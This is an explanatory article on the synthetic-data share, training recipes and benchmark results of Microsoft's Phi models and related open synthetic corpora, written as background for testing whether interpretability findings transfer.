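# Microsoft's Phi models and other synthetic-heavy language models as tests of whether interpretability findings transfer

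## How the training text was generated and how much of it is synthetic

Phi is a family of small language models that Microsoft has released since June 2023. Microsoft trained them partly on synthetic text, meaning text that another language model wrote, much of it in the form of textbooks and exercises. Most findings in mechanistic interpretability, the study of which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour and how, come from models trained on web text, such as OpenAI's GPT-2 and the Pythia research models. Phi therefore offers a test of whether those findings transfer, that is, whether they hold on a different kind of model. Transfer can mean that a method of study still works, that the same kind of mechanism is present, or that researchers can reuse a tool built for one model on another. The most informative cases are synthetic-heavy models, whose pretraining text (the large body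 of text a model learns from first) is mostly synthetic, so the synthetic share of each model's text matters.

Developers count synthetic text in two ways, which can give different results. They can count unique tokens (words or word fragments), so that a document counts once however often training repeats it, or they can count all the tokens used in training, repeats included. In the training text of phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model of December 2024, synthetic text makes up less than half of the unique tokens but more than half when repeats are included. Web rewrites, which are web pages that a model has rephrased, are harder to classify because a model generated the words but a person supplied the content. They belong in the synthetic total, but they should also be listed separately wherever the developers give a figure, because a rephrased web page may carry over the web's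 topics and facts in a way that a textbook written to order does not.

### phi-1: mostly filtered code

The series began in June 2023 with phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes short Python functions. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Textbooks Are All You Need*, examined random samples from the usual code collections and judged many of them of little use to a learner. Some snippets depended on other files, others only set constants or configured buttons, and algorithms were often buried in long, poorly documented functions. They conjectured that a language model, like a student, would learn better from clear, self-contained text. They therefore filtered human-written code and generated new text, and the paper uses the phrase "textbook quality" for both, though the two operations are quite different.

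The team first filtered existing code. They started with the Python part of The Stack, a public collection of permissively licensed source code, and posts from the question site StackOverflow, which together held over 35 million files and over 35 billion tokens. They had GPT-4 grade about 100,000 of these samples for their educational value to a student learning basic coding. They then trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) to predict GPT-4's grade from the vector that an existing code model, CodeGen, produced for each sample. The classifier needed little enough compute to run over the whole collection, and the team kept about 6 billion tokens, roughly one in six. GPT-4 wrote none of this text, but its judgement of what is instructive shaped the selection, so even the human-written part of phi-1's training data is far from a neutral sample of human code.

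The team used GPT-3.5 to generate the synthetic part, and the main obstacle was getting varied text. A model asked a million times for a coding textbook returns the same few concepts with small changes. Gunasekar and colleagues adapted a method from TinyStories, an earlier corpus of machine-written children's stories, in which each prompt included random words that the story had to use. For the textbooks, they varied the topic and the intended audience. The result was somewhat under 1 billion tokens of prose interleaved with code. One passage explains what a singular matrix is and then builds a function that checks whether the determinant is zero. A second generated set contains about 180 million tokens of exercises, each consisting of a function header, a description of the task and a solution. The team varied these mainly by constraining the function names.

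Microsoft's publication page for *Textbooks Are All You Need* gives the specific version of the teacher model (the model that wrote the synthetic text), gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. It also lists competition code as a human source, which the paper's own list of datasets omits. Gunasekar and colleagues withheld some details of the generation for what they call proprietary reasons, so outsiders can approximate the method but can't reproduce it exactly.

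The model was first pretrained on the filtered code and the textbooks together, for a little over 50 billion tokens in total across about eight passes. It was then finetuned on the exercises, which raised its coding scores far more than their small number would suggest.

By token count, phi-1's pretraining text is about six parts human code to one part synthetic textbook, or at most 14% synthetic. Finetuning on synthetic data changes the balance little. Its 6,000 steps, each with 256 sequences of 2,048 tokens, total about 3 billion tokens, which would bring the synthetic share of all the tokens used in training to just under a fifth. Despite the paper's title, phi-1 was trained mostly on carefully chosen human code, so it is a poor test case for what synthetic pretraining does.

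### phi-1.5: the nearly pure case

*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (Li, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) describes phi-1.5, which has the same architecture as phi-1 but mostly new training text. The researchers wanted the new text to cover common sense and general knowledge, including science, daily activities, and what other people are likely to think and feel. They chose 20,000 topics by hand and generated roughly 20 billion tokens of textbook-like prose about them, with samples from web datasets in the prompts for variety. They also reused phi-1's 7 billion tokens, which include 6 billion tokens of filtered code, the only part of the total that people wrote.

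The share follows directly:

- Unique tokens: 20 billion new and 1 billion old synthetic tokens, out of 27 billion, which is 78%. (Li and colleagues round the corpus to 30 billion in their summary table; on that figure the share is 80%.)
- Tokens seen: the model read 150 billion, of which 80% came from the new synthetic text and 20% from phi-1's data. If phi-1's data kept its own proportions, another 3% or so was synthetic, for about 83% in all.

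Either figure understates how unusual phi-1.5 is. The human-written part of its training data is code, so outside code comments and StackOverflow posts, nearly all the ordinary English in that data was generated by another model. A finding about how phi-1.5 handles English prose is therefore close to a finding about a model trained on no human prose. Human writing still influenced phi-1.5 indirectly, through the web samples in the prompts and through whatever the teacher model had learned from the web.

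Li and colleagues do not name that teacher. Microsoft's later documentation for phi-2 suggests it was GPT-3.5, since it describes phi-2 as using phi-1.5's data sources and attributes the synthetic text to GPT-3.5.

Li and colleagues also trained two variants of phi-1.5 to find out what web text adds. For these they prepared 95 billion tokens of filtered web data, with 88 billion from Falcon RefinedWeb, a cleaned crawl of the web, and 7 billion from The Stack and StackOverflow. Phi-1.5-web-only was trained only on this filtered data, with no synthetic text. Phi-1.5-web was trained on a mixture of about 40% filtered web data, 20% code data from phi-1 and 40% new synthetic prose. All three models share an architecture, so phi-1.5 and phi-1.5-web-only would be a nearly ideal pair for testing whether synthetic text changes a model's internals. But Li and colleagues announced open weights only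 for phi-1.5, so interpretability researchers outside Microsoft have had to find web-trained comparison models elsewhere.

### phi-2 and phi-3: shares that Microsoft has not given

For phi-2, released in December 2023, the synthetic share can no longer be calculated, because Microsoft's model card, *phi-2*, does not break down the 250-billion-token dataset into synthetic and web text. According to the card, the model has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, including repeats. GPT-3.5 wrote the synthetic text. GPT-4 assessed the web text, which came from Falcon RefinedWeb and SlimPajama, another public web-based corpus.

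If the dataset contains all of phi-1.5's synthetic text, the share is at least 8%, which is too low a minimum to be of much use. On the same card, Microsoft attributes the model's wordiness to a training set that is "primarily textbooks", which, taken literally, would put the share above half. In a data summary added to the model's page two years after release, Microsoft (2025) gives the corpus size as between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens and answers only "Yes" to the question of whether it used synthetic data. In Stanford CRFM's *Microsoft*, an entry in an index of how openly developers document their models, the assessors gave phi-2 the point for disclosing its data sources because Microsoft had named them.

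In its announcement, *Phi-2*, Microsoft Research reports that it started from phi-1.5 and embedded "its knowledge" in the larger model, which sped up training and raised benchmark scores, but it does not explain the procedure. If the team copied or stretched phi-1.5's weights, then phi-2 inherited some of its internal structure, and a mechanism found in both models would count as one observation instead of two. The missing explanation matters in practice because Microsoft Research recommends phi-2 for mechanistic interpretability work, and researchers have used it for that.

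Phi-3, released in April 2024, was trained at a far larger scale than earlier Phi models. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, while phi-3-small (7 billion parameters) and phi-3-medium (14 billion) were each trained on 4.8 trillion. The first of two training phases used mostly web sources, to teach general knowledge and language. The second combined an even more strictly filtered subset of that web text with "some synthetic data", to teach logical reasoning and various niche skills. The report does not give the synthetic share of the data or name the model that generated it.

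The later *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) narrows the range. It states that most of phi-3's training tokens went into the first phase, which was largely filtered web text, and that the second phase consisted primarily of synthetic tokens. "Primarily" is much stronger than "some", but the second phase still accounts for less than half of the tokens, so the synthetic share of phi-3's training text is probably below half, perhaps well below. Phi-3 is at most a model whose training ended on synthetic text. If a finding from a web-trained model also holds in phi-3, the agreement is only weak evidence about synthetic data, because phi-3 is mostly web-trained too.

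Microsoft filtered phi-3's web text to keep pages that build reasoning and drop those that merely hold facts, in order to save the small model's capacity. The report gives the example of a Premier League result from a particular day, which might be good training text for a frontier model, but Microsoft removed it for phi-3. Because the filter removed trivia on purpose, a Phi model's thin knowledge of trivia is not necessarily an effect of synthetic data. Phi-3-small received an additional 10% of multilingual data. The later phi-3.5 models received more multilingual and long documents in an intermediate stage of training, but Microsoft again gave no figures for the mixture.

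Abdin and colleagues also state that the earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4, meaning they learned to imitate its capabilities. For phi-1 and phi-2, this conflicts with Microsoft's documentation, which describes GPT-3.5 as writing the synthetic text and GPT-4 as only grading text. The statement may be imprecise, or it may refer to phi-3, whose teacher model remains unnamed.

### phi-4: a published mixture

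Phi-4 is the only large Phi model whose training data composition is available to outsiders. It was pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens. Abdin and colleagues report each source's fraction of the training tokens, its number of unique tokens, and the number of passes over it. The figures for tokens seen in the table below are the fractions multiplied by 10 trillion.

| Source | Fraction of training | Unique tokens | Passes | Tokens seen | Who wrote it |
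|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web | 15% | 1.3T | 1.2 | 1.5T | People |
| Web rewrites | 15% | 290B | 5.2 | 1.5T | A model, from web pages |
| Synthetic | 40% | 290B | 13.8 | 4T | A model, from seeds |
| Code | 20% | 820B | 2.4 | 2T | Both, in undisclosed proportion |
| Acquired sources (academic text, books) | 10% | 580B | 1.7 | 1T | People |

The two synthetic rows make up 55% of phi-4's training tokens. The code row combines synthetic and raw code without giving the proportions, so the true synthetic share is between 55% and 75%. The synthetic share of unique tokens is smaller. The corpus has about 3.3 trillion unique tokens, and the two synthetic rows account for 580 billion of them, or 18%. If all the code were synthetic too, the share would be 43%. Most of the unique text was therefore written by people, but the synthetic text was repeated much more often during training. An interpretability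 result on phi-4 that appears to be about synthetic text could instead be about repetition.

In the report, Abdin and colleagues describe 50 broad types of synthetic dataset that total about 400 billion tokens, but the two rows in the table hold 290 billion each, and they do not reconcile the figures. *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision handling everyday vision-language tasks*, Microsoft's product page for a later model, describes phi-4 as "trained on 400 billion tokens". Microsoft seems to have mistaken the size of the synthetic collection for the total number of tokens used in training.

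#### From seed to training text

The generation methods had also changed since phi-1. A prompt for phi-1's textbooks contained little more than a topic and an audience. For phi-4, nearly everything started from a seed, a high-quality piece of human material. The team collected seeds in three ways. They cut excerpts from web pages, books and code repositories, first selecting pages with educational potential and then scoring individual passages for facts and reasoning. They gathered questions from websites and forums, had a model answer each one several times, and discarded those on which all the answers agreed (too easy) or none did (too hard, or unclear). They treated the majority answer as correct. They also had a model find chains of deduction in books, scientific papers and code, and turn the steps into questions with answers.

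The team then transformed the seeds by prompting models in several steps. One step rewrote the useful content of a passage as an exercise, a discussion or a structured reasoning task. In another, a model repeatedly criticised and revised its own draft, using a rubric on reasoning and factual accuracy. For code, the team often started with an existing snippet, had a model write an instruction that would call for it, and placed the instruction before the code. A model then regenerated the code from the instruction, and the team kept only the pairs where the new code stayed close to the original. They also ran tests on synthetic code where they could.

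On this view, the "synthetic" and "web rewrites" rows differ in degree, since both start with human text and end with a model's wording. A web rewrite stays close to its source page, while an exercise based on the same page may keep only one fact from it. Abdin and colleagues treat web rewrites as a subcategory of synthetic data and do not explain where they drew the boundary.

Abdin and colleagues call GPT-4o phi-4's teacher, but they do not say which model produced each of the 50 types of synthetic data. After pretraining, they finetuned phi-4 on about 8 billion tokens of chat-style text, generating several responses to each prompt and having a model pick the best. They then trained it on preference pairs, about 850,000 of which came from responses by GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and phi-4 itself, with GPT-4o as the judge.

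#### Why not simply use the web?

Abdin and colleagues give two reasons for preferring synthetic data to human text, and they deny that it is a cheap substitute. The first is that synthetic text is easier to learn from. A person who writes out a solution to a mathematics problem may put the answer on the first line, having worked it out elsewhere. A model trained on this page has to predict the answer before it has seen any of the work. A language model produces each token from the tokens before it, so every step in its text is one that some model could predict from what precedes it. Abdin and colleagues call this a form of "spoonfeeding".

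Their second reason is that a model writing in the style of a chat assistant may assign a low probability to a fact that appears only in the style of a web forum. Rewriting the fact in the assistant's style during training should make it easier to retrieve later.

Neither reason is backed by an experiment that isolates it. The first is more interesting for interpretability. Most of what researchers know about how language models work internally concerns the mechanisms that predict the next token. If synthetic text makes that task systematically easier, some difference in those mechanisms would be unsurprising, though hard to specify in advance.

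The report contains evidence that human text has benefits that synthetic text lacks. Questions that people wrote were substantially more effective than synthetic questions, and rewritten versions of them helped less than the originals. Small errors in a seed severely damaged the documents derived from it. In trials, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on no web text except in rewritten form was well behind phi-3 in knowledge of trivia. To choose the final mixture, the team ran trials of 1 trillion tokens, mostly on a 7-billion-parameter model. Some mixtures with more synthetic text did marginally better on the average of their benchmarks, but the team still added web text and acquired sources to improve knowledge. The 40% in the table is therefore a compromise among test scores and isn't based on a theory of how much synthetic text a model should be trained on.

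### The family side by side

| Model | Parameters | Unique tokens | Tokens seen | Synthetic share | Teacher | Weights released | Data released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | 1.3B | under 7B | about 50B, plus finetuning | at most about 14% of pretraining text | GPT-3.5 | yes | no |
| phi-1.5 | 1.3B | about 27B | 150B | 78% of unique tokens, about 83% of tokens seen | undisclosed; probably GPT-3.5 | yes | no |
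| phi-2 | 2.7B | 250B | 1.4T | undisclosed | GPT-3.5 | yes | no |
| phi-3-mini | 3.8B | undisclosed | 3.3T | undisclosed; probably under half | undisclosed | yes | no |
| phi-3-small, phi-3-medium | 7B, 14B | undisclosed | 4.8T each | undisclosed; probably under half | undisclosed | yes | no |
| phi-4 | 14B | about 3.3T | about 10T | 55% to 75% of tokens seen, 18% to 43% of unique tokens | GPT-4o | yes | no |
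| Phi-4-mini | 3.8B | undisclosed (a "5 trillion" corpus) | undisclosed | undisclosed | undisclosed, apart from text reused from phi-4 | yes | no |

The last column is the same in every row. Microsoft has released model weights openly, but not the training text. Phi-2 carries the permissive MIT licence, and Tweakers' *Microsoft maakt zijn kleine taalmodel Phi-4 opensource* reports that Microsoft released phi-4 under the same licence, a few weeks later than promised. A researcher who finds an odd neuron in phi-2 can measure when it fires on text they choose, but cannot look up what in the training text produced it.

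Microsoft released phi-1.5 and phi-2 as base models but finetuned phi-3-mini for chat before release, a difference the table does not show. Any difference between phi-2 and phi-3-mini may therefore come from the finetuning as easily as from the mixture.

### The Phi releases of 2025 and 2026

Microsoft has released several more Phi models since phi-4 but has not published a new mixture table for any of them. Of these, only Phi-4-mini, from early 2025, has a new pretraining corpus. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) lists four changes from phi-3.5-mini: a better quality filter, more instruction-style mathematics and code, the synthetic data from phi-4, and a larger proportion of reasoning text. It gives the corpus size as 5 trillion tokens but does not give the share of each component or specify whether the total includes repeats.

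The same report covers an experimental reasoning version of Phi-4-mini, which Microsoft trained further on about 60 billion tokens of step-by-step solutions from larger reasoning models. The released Phi-4-mini was not trained on this text. Microsoft later released Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning, another 3.8-billion-parameter model for mathematical reasoning, and announced it in *Reasoning reimagined*.

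The remaining releases inherit phi-4's pretraining and therefore its disclosed data mixture. According to Microsoft's announcement, Phi-4-reasoning is phi-4 finetuned on worked solutions, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus adds reinforcement learning. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) reports that the better-performing settings in early trials used OpenAI's o3-mini as the teacher, and that the team added synthetic mathematics problems requiring short, exact answers. Microsoft released Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B on March 4, 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters*, 2026). In *Phi-4-reasoning-vision and the lessons of training a multimodal reasoning model*, Microsoft's engineers describe it as an image encoder joined to the Phi-4-reasoning model. Its language component was therefore pretrained on the same 10 trillion tokens as phi-4 in 2024.

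Microsoft seems to be dropping the Phi name on small devices. Microsoft (2026) previewed a model called Aion-1.0-Instruct for its Edge browser in June, and Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* that the finished 2.3-billion-parameter model replaced Phi-4-mini there in November. That replacement doesn't show that Aion follows the Phi recipe.

### Synthetic corpora that anyone can read

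Two projects outside Microsoft are more useful than any Phi model for connecting a mechanism to the training text that produced it, because they published that text.

The first is Cosmopedia, which Loubna Ben Allal, Anton Lozhkov and colleagues at the company Hugging Face released in early 2024 as an open attempt to reproduce the kind of data behind phi-1.5. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, generated about 25 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles in some 30 million files. The team sorted web pages by topic, and most of the prompts contained an extract from one of these pages and asked for a text on a related subject in a given style for a given audience. The rest drew on course outlines and other educational material. The corpus is publicly available to download, and later work on synthetic pretraining, such as *Demystifying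 Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), cites its Hugging Face page.

The same group trained Cosmo-1B, which has 1.8 billion parameters despite its name, to test the corpus. They added about 5 billion tokens of mostly human-written code and mathematics, bringing the total to 30 billion, and trained the model on 180 billion tokens. About 83% of its unique text is synthetic, close to phi-1.5's 78%. The two training sets are also similar in size and in how they combine synthetic prose with human code. Cosmo-1B's weights and synthetic text are both open, making it the closest open counterpart to phi-1.5, although its teacher model and architecture are different.

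Pleias, a French company that specialises in openly licensed training data, released a corpus called SYNTH in November 2025. It starts from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles, chosen from the lists of "vital" topics that Wikipedia's editors maintain. Pleias finetuned small models to expand these articles into questions, reasoning traces, answers and other exercises. It then trained two models, Baguettotron (321 million parameters) and Monad (56 million), on SYNTH alone, so their training text is 100% synthetic, a higher share than in any Phi model. Pleias released the weights as well. Both models are very small and have many more layers than is normal for their size, so an unusual finding in Baguettotron could easily come from its depth rather than from the synthetic data.

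Synthetic text is no longer confined to small models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mixture, 17 trillion tokens of which were used to train Arcee's largest model. DatologyAI, which prepared the data, generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion of multilingual text made by similar methods, and about 800 billion of code. If all of it entered the mixture once, the synthetic share would be around 40%. That is of the same order as phi-4's share, but the composition is very different, since most of the text is rewritten from the web and little is written from scratch. The use of synthetic text in large models also makes it harder to find a recent "web-trained" model to compare with Phi. Older models such as GPT-2 and Pythia, whose training text predates the practice, are safer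 for that purpose, though they differ from Phi in many other ways.

### gpt-oss

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, open-weight models released in August 2025, may also have been trained largely on synthetic text. A few days after the release, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argued that they were, in a blog post titled *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*. His evidence was circumstantial. The models did well on benchmarks but seemed weak on some ordinary subjects, such as popular culture, as Phi models tend to be. Sébastien Bubeck, a leading figure in the Phi work, had moved from Microsoft to OpenAI. Goedecke also reasoned that a company has a motive to control the training data of an open-weight model because it can't control the weights after release.

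All of this is compatible with either a synthetic-heavy corpus or a heavily filtered human one, since filtering alone can remove trivia, as phi-3's filter shows. OpenAI's model card describes a text dataset of trillions of tokens with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, but does not give the share that is synthetic. Unless OpenAI says more, an interpretability result on gpt-oss cannot be used as evidence for or against transfer to synthetic-heavy models.

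## What models trained on generated textbooks do well and badly

Since 2023, Phi models have been strong on code, mathematics and science questions and weak on trivia. Goedecke saw the same profile in gpt-oss when he called it "basically Phi-5". Most of the scores behind this profile date from 2023 and 2024, so they are out of date as a guide to what language models can do. They are still useful for interpretability because they suggest where a synthetic-heavy model's internals might differ from those of a web-trained model. Leaked benchmark questions may have inflated some of the scores, though this is disputed.

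### Phi-1 and its exercises

Phi-1 solved 50.6% of the problems in HumanEval and 55.5% of those in MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Programs) at the first attempt. HumanEval consists of 164 short Python tasks, in which the model receives a function header and a description and must write code that passes a set of tests. MBPP is similar. These were remarkable results in June 2023 for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. StarCoder, a code model twelve times larger, scored 33.6% and 52.7% in the comparison that Gunasekar and colleagues compiled, largely from scores reported by each model's developers. GPT-3.5, which generated phi-1's synthetic training data, scored 47% on HumanEval. A 350-million-parameter model trained the same way as phi-1 scored 45% on HumanEval.

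Most of this came from the exercises. Before finetuning, phi-1 solved 29% of HumanEval. For the 350-million-parameter model, the scores at each stage separate the ingredients further:

- 12.2% with unfiltered code, after about 200 billion tokens, when the score had levelled off
- 17.7% with filtered code, after roughly 75 billion tokens
- 20.1% with filtered code and synthetic textbooks
- 45% after finetuning on the exercises

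Adding the synthetic textbooks therefore helped the model solve four more of HumanEval's 164 problems, while finetuning on the exercises helped it solve about forty more. The exercises have the same form as HumanEval's tasks, so some of the jump may reflect practice with the format. Gunasekar and colleagues suggest that finetuning also helped the model reorganise knowledge from pretraining. After finetuning, phi-1 became better at using Pygame and Tkinter, libraries for games and windowed applications that the exercises do not contain. Before finetuning, it had produced valid-looking but pointless calls to them. The evidence for this claim about the model's internals comes from a handful of chosen prompts.

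### What web text added to phi-1.5

The two variants of phi-1.5 give a more direct comparison of synthetic and web text. Li and colleagues tested all three models without instruction finetuning. The scores below are percentages.

| Benchmark | What it tests | phi-1.5 | phi-1.5-web-only | phi-1.5-web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 73.4 | 60.4 | 74.0 |
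| ARC-Easy | school science | 75.6 | 66.6 | 76.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 44.4 | 32.9 | 44.9 |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions about a passage | 75.8 | 63.2 | 72.8 |
| SIQA | social situations | 52.6 | 41.4 | 53.0 |
| PIQA | everyday physical tasks | 76.6 | 74.3 | 77.0 |
| HellaSwag | choosing the likeliest continuation | 47.6 | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| MMLU | academic and professional subjects | 37.6 | 30.9 | 37.9 |
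| OpenbookQA | elementary science | 37.2 | 27.4 | 36.0 |
| SQuAD | finding an answer in a passage | 72 | not reported | 74 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics problems | 40.2 | under 3 | 44.6 |
| HumanEval | Python functions | 34.1 | 17.2 | 41.4 |
| MBPP | Python functions | 37.7 | 27.3 | 43.5 |

Phi-1.5 averages about 11 points more than the web-only model on the five common-sense benchmarks at the top. Its lead shrinks to 2 points on PIQA and disappears on HellaSwag. Li and colleagues say that HellaSwag arguably depends more on memorised knowledge than on common sense, which would fit the later Phi results on trivia.

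The GSM8K scores appear to differ enormously, but they may not be directly comparable. Li and colleagues mark the scores of phi-1.5 and phi-1.5-web as obtained "via coding", meaning that the model wrote a program to solve the problem, but they don't mark the web-only score this way.

Adding web text to the synthetic mixture changed the average common-sense score by only 0.2 points. It raised the language scores by 2 points at most and lowered OpenbookQA slightly. The clear gains were in mathematics and code, with increases of 4 points on GSM8K, 7 on HumanEval and 6 on MBPP. Ordinary web prose seems unlikely to improve Python, but phi-1.5-web was also trained on 300 billion tokens, twice as many as phi-1.5. At the stated proportions, about 60 billion of those tokens came from phi-1's code data, compared with 30 billion for phi-1.5, so the additional training on code could explain the Python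 gains.

None of these benchmarks measures how well the model recalls names, dates or other isolated facts without help, so Li and colleagues did not test the ability that web text would most plausibly improve.

### Toxic text

Li and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on almost no web prose is less likely to produce toxic text. They wrote 86 prompts designed to elicit toxic text and graded each continuation by hand as "pass", "fail" or "did not understand". Phi-1.5 received 47 passes, 34 fails and 4 grades of "did not understand", which total 85 rather than 86. Llama2-7B and Falcon-7B each received 19 passes, with 54 and 50 fails respectively, and their remaining continuations were graded "did not understand".

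One prompt is about what an AI that has just become self-aware would do first. Falcon-7B continued it with a plan to kill humans, while Phi-1.5 wrote that the AI would try to understand the motives behind the directives it had received, then drifted into a lesson on theory of mind (the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to others).

The team ran a second test based on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and benign sentences about demographic groups. They used 6,541 sentences covering 13 groups to measure how readily each model would produce the toxic ones compared with the benign ones. They conclude that phi-1.5 is less prone to toxic text than some other base models but far from immune.

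The result is plausible, but the hand-graded test cannot show that synthetic data caused it. Llama2-7B and Falcon-7B are more than five times larger than phi-1.5 and come from other developers. Phi-1.5-web-only would have been a much better comparison, but the team reports no hand-graded counts for it. The training text may also have come from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had finetuned to be polite.

### Phi-4: better at reasoning, worse at trivia

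The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from phi-4's development. Abdin and colleagues trained two 13-billion-parameter models without original web pages, one only on synthetic text written from seeds and the other on equal shares of that text and web rewrites. The table shows how many points each model scored above or below phi-3-medium, which was trained on a mixture of web and synthetic text.

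| Benchmark | Synthetic only | Synthetic and web rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.8 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | +4.0 | +4.1 |
| GSM8K | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +4.9 | +8.1 |
| HumanEval | +12.1 | +13.3 |
| MBPP | +5.0 | +7.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.0 | +3.0 |
| TriviaQA | −14.8 | −7.7 |

TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, is the only benchmark on which either model did worse. Abdin and colleagues report that models trained only on synthetic text also invented more facts. Repetition complicates these results, since each model went through every source more than 20 times. The team saw scores improve on every benchmark throughout training, which makes simple overfitting unlikely, but a corpus with this much repetition contains fewer distinct facts than a web corpus of the same length.

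A second experiment compared mixtures directly, keeping code and acquired sources at 25% of the training tokens and varying how the other 75% was split among synthetic text, filtered web pages and web rewrites. These 1-trillion-token trials led to the final recipe, and the differences below are relative to that recipe.

| How the 75% was divided | MMLU | MATH | HumanEval | TriviaQA | Mean of eight benchmarks |
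|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among all three | −3.3 | −5.4 | −1.2 | +3.3 | −2.2 |
| Synthetic only | +3.3 | +4.0 | −6.1 | −3.0 | +0.8 |
| Synthetic and web rewrites | +0.6 | +1.2 | −1.2 | −3.7 | +0.4 |
| Synthetic and web pages | −0.6 | −0.7 | −4.3 | +6.9 | 0.0 |

The last two rows are the most informative. Using original pages instead of rewrites raised TriviaQA by 10.6 points and lowered MMLU by about 1 point and MATH by about 2. The rewrites did not improve TriviaQA here, although they had halved the deficit in the 13-billion-parameter experiment. Abdin and colleagues do not discuss this discrepancy, but it might be because these models were trained for a shorter time or because all of them were trained on some human text. The HumanEval results are weaker evidence, because a difference of 6 points is only ten problems.

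The final mixture largely avoided the loss. After pretraining, phi-4 scored 10.3 points higher than phi-3-medium on MMLU-Pro and 8.9 higher on MATH, and only 0.7 lower on TriviaQA. The finished model also scored higher than its teacher, GPT-4o, on MATH (80.4 to 74.6) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (56.1 to 50.6).

On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, phi-4 scored 3.0, against 7.6 for phi-3-medium and 39.4 for GPT-4o. Much of phi-4's low score comes from finetuning, which trained it to decline questions that it usually got wrong. SimpleQA's scoring penalises this. In a hypothetical case from Abdin and colleagues, a model that answers every question and gets 6% right scores 6. If it learns to decline 94% of the questions and gets half of the rest right, its score falls to about 5.6, although it makes up far fewer answers. Before finetuning, phi-4 scored higher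 than the finished version of Qwen-2.5-14B, a model of similar size, which scored 5.4. The TriviaQA results from the controlled trials are therefore much better evidence of a factual gap than the published SimpleQA score.

### Why trivia suffers

The likely explanation is that a generated corpus doesn't mention rare facts often enough for the model to learn them, though none of the Phi experiments tests this directly.

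A teacher model tends to write what is most typical of a subject. Phi-1.5's 20 billion tokens of new prose cover 20,000 topics, or about a million tokens per topic, which is enough to explain photosynthesis many times over. A minor politician's election result would appear only if a prompt happened to lead there and the teacher could reproduce it. GPT-4o's score on SimpleQA suggests that, as a teacher writing without a source, it would omit or misstate many such facts.

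These models learn procedures more reliably than rare facts. Long division or a loop over a list appears in thousands of examples with different numbers and names, and learning from each one helps the model with the others. This may also be why errors in the generated text did so little harm to phi-1, which learned to program competently even though Gunasekar and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5's output had a high error rate. Many correct solutions can outweigh a few wrong ones, but if a fact appears only once and is wrong, the model sees no other example that corrects it.

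The 13-billion-parameter results fit the frequency account, since rewrites can carry over facts from their source pages and training on them halved the deficit. The shorter trials fit it less well. A rival explanation is that models may fail to recall facts when prompted in a different style from the one they learned them in, which Abdin and colleagues give as a reason for rewriting. Someone could test the frequency account on Cosmopedia by counting how often each fact appears and checking whether the count predicts what Cosmo-1B can recall.

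### Weaknesses that the developers state

Gunasekar and colleagues acknowledge that phi-1 knows little about specific programming interfaces and less common Python packages. Microsoft gave a similar warning about phi-4 eighteen months later. Simon Willison, in *10 posts tagged “phi”* on his blog, quotes Microsoft's statement that most of phi-4's training data is in Python and uses common packages such as `math`, `random` and `datetime`. This must refer to the code data, since code makes up only a fifth of phi-4's training tokens. Microsoft advises users to check by hand any code that uses other packages or languages.

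Phi-1 was sensitive to the wording of prompts. It could write a three-layer neural network to a detailed specification but failed when the specification called for four layers. It tended to succeed again when the prompt began with `import torch`. It set a coordinate to zero when the prompt used the words "stays unchanged", but not when the wording was "stays at x". Grammatical errors in a prompt also lowered its performance substantially. Gunasekar and colleagues suspect that the exercises contained too few long prompts and that the filter removed too much ordinary, untidy language. The model was also poor at counting, and made three text fields when asked for a window with two text fields and three buttons.

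**Instruction following.** On IFEval, which tests whether models follow exact instructions such as formatting requirements, phi-4 scored 63.0 and Qwen-2.5-14B scored 78.7. Abdin and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and attribute it partly to synthetic data that focused on questions and reasoning. They expect that synthetic data written to teach instruction following would fix it. If so, the weakness results from what Microsoft chose to generate and is little evidence about generated text in general. Phi-4 also sometimes gives long answers to simple questions because its training data contains many worked solutions.

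Phi-4 sometimes invents a biography when asked "Who is X?" about a plausible but made-up name. Before finetuning on refusals, it almost never replied that it didn't know, even when asked for the 297th-ranked tennis player in the world. Abdin and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's size. Small models trained on web text also invent facts, and only the comparison with synthetic-only training suggests that generated text makes the problem worse.

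### The 2025 scaling study

Microsoft's ablations involve a few models and undisclosed text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), by researchers mainly at Meta and Virginia Tech, is much more systematic. The team trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text from CommonCrawl, a public crawl of the web, with three kinds of generated text:

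- web rewrites in the style of a good encyclopedia
- web rewrites in the form of questions and answers
- textbooks in the manner of phi-1.5, for which a model turned a web page into a ten-chapter outline and then wrote each chapter from the outline alone

A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral generated all the synthetic text for the main experiments. For each kind of synthetic text, the team trained models on data that was 0%, 33%, 67% and 100% synthetic and measured validation loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The test text was human-written English from sources such as books, court opinions, patents and film subtitles.

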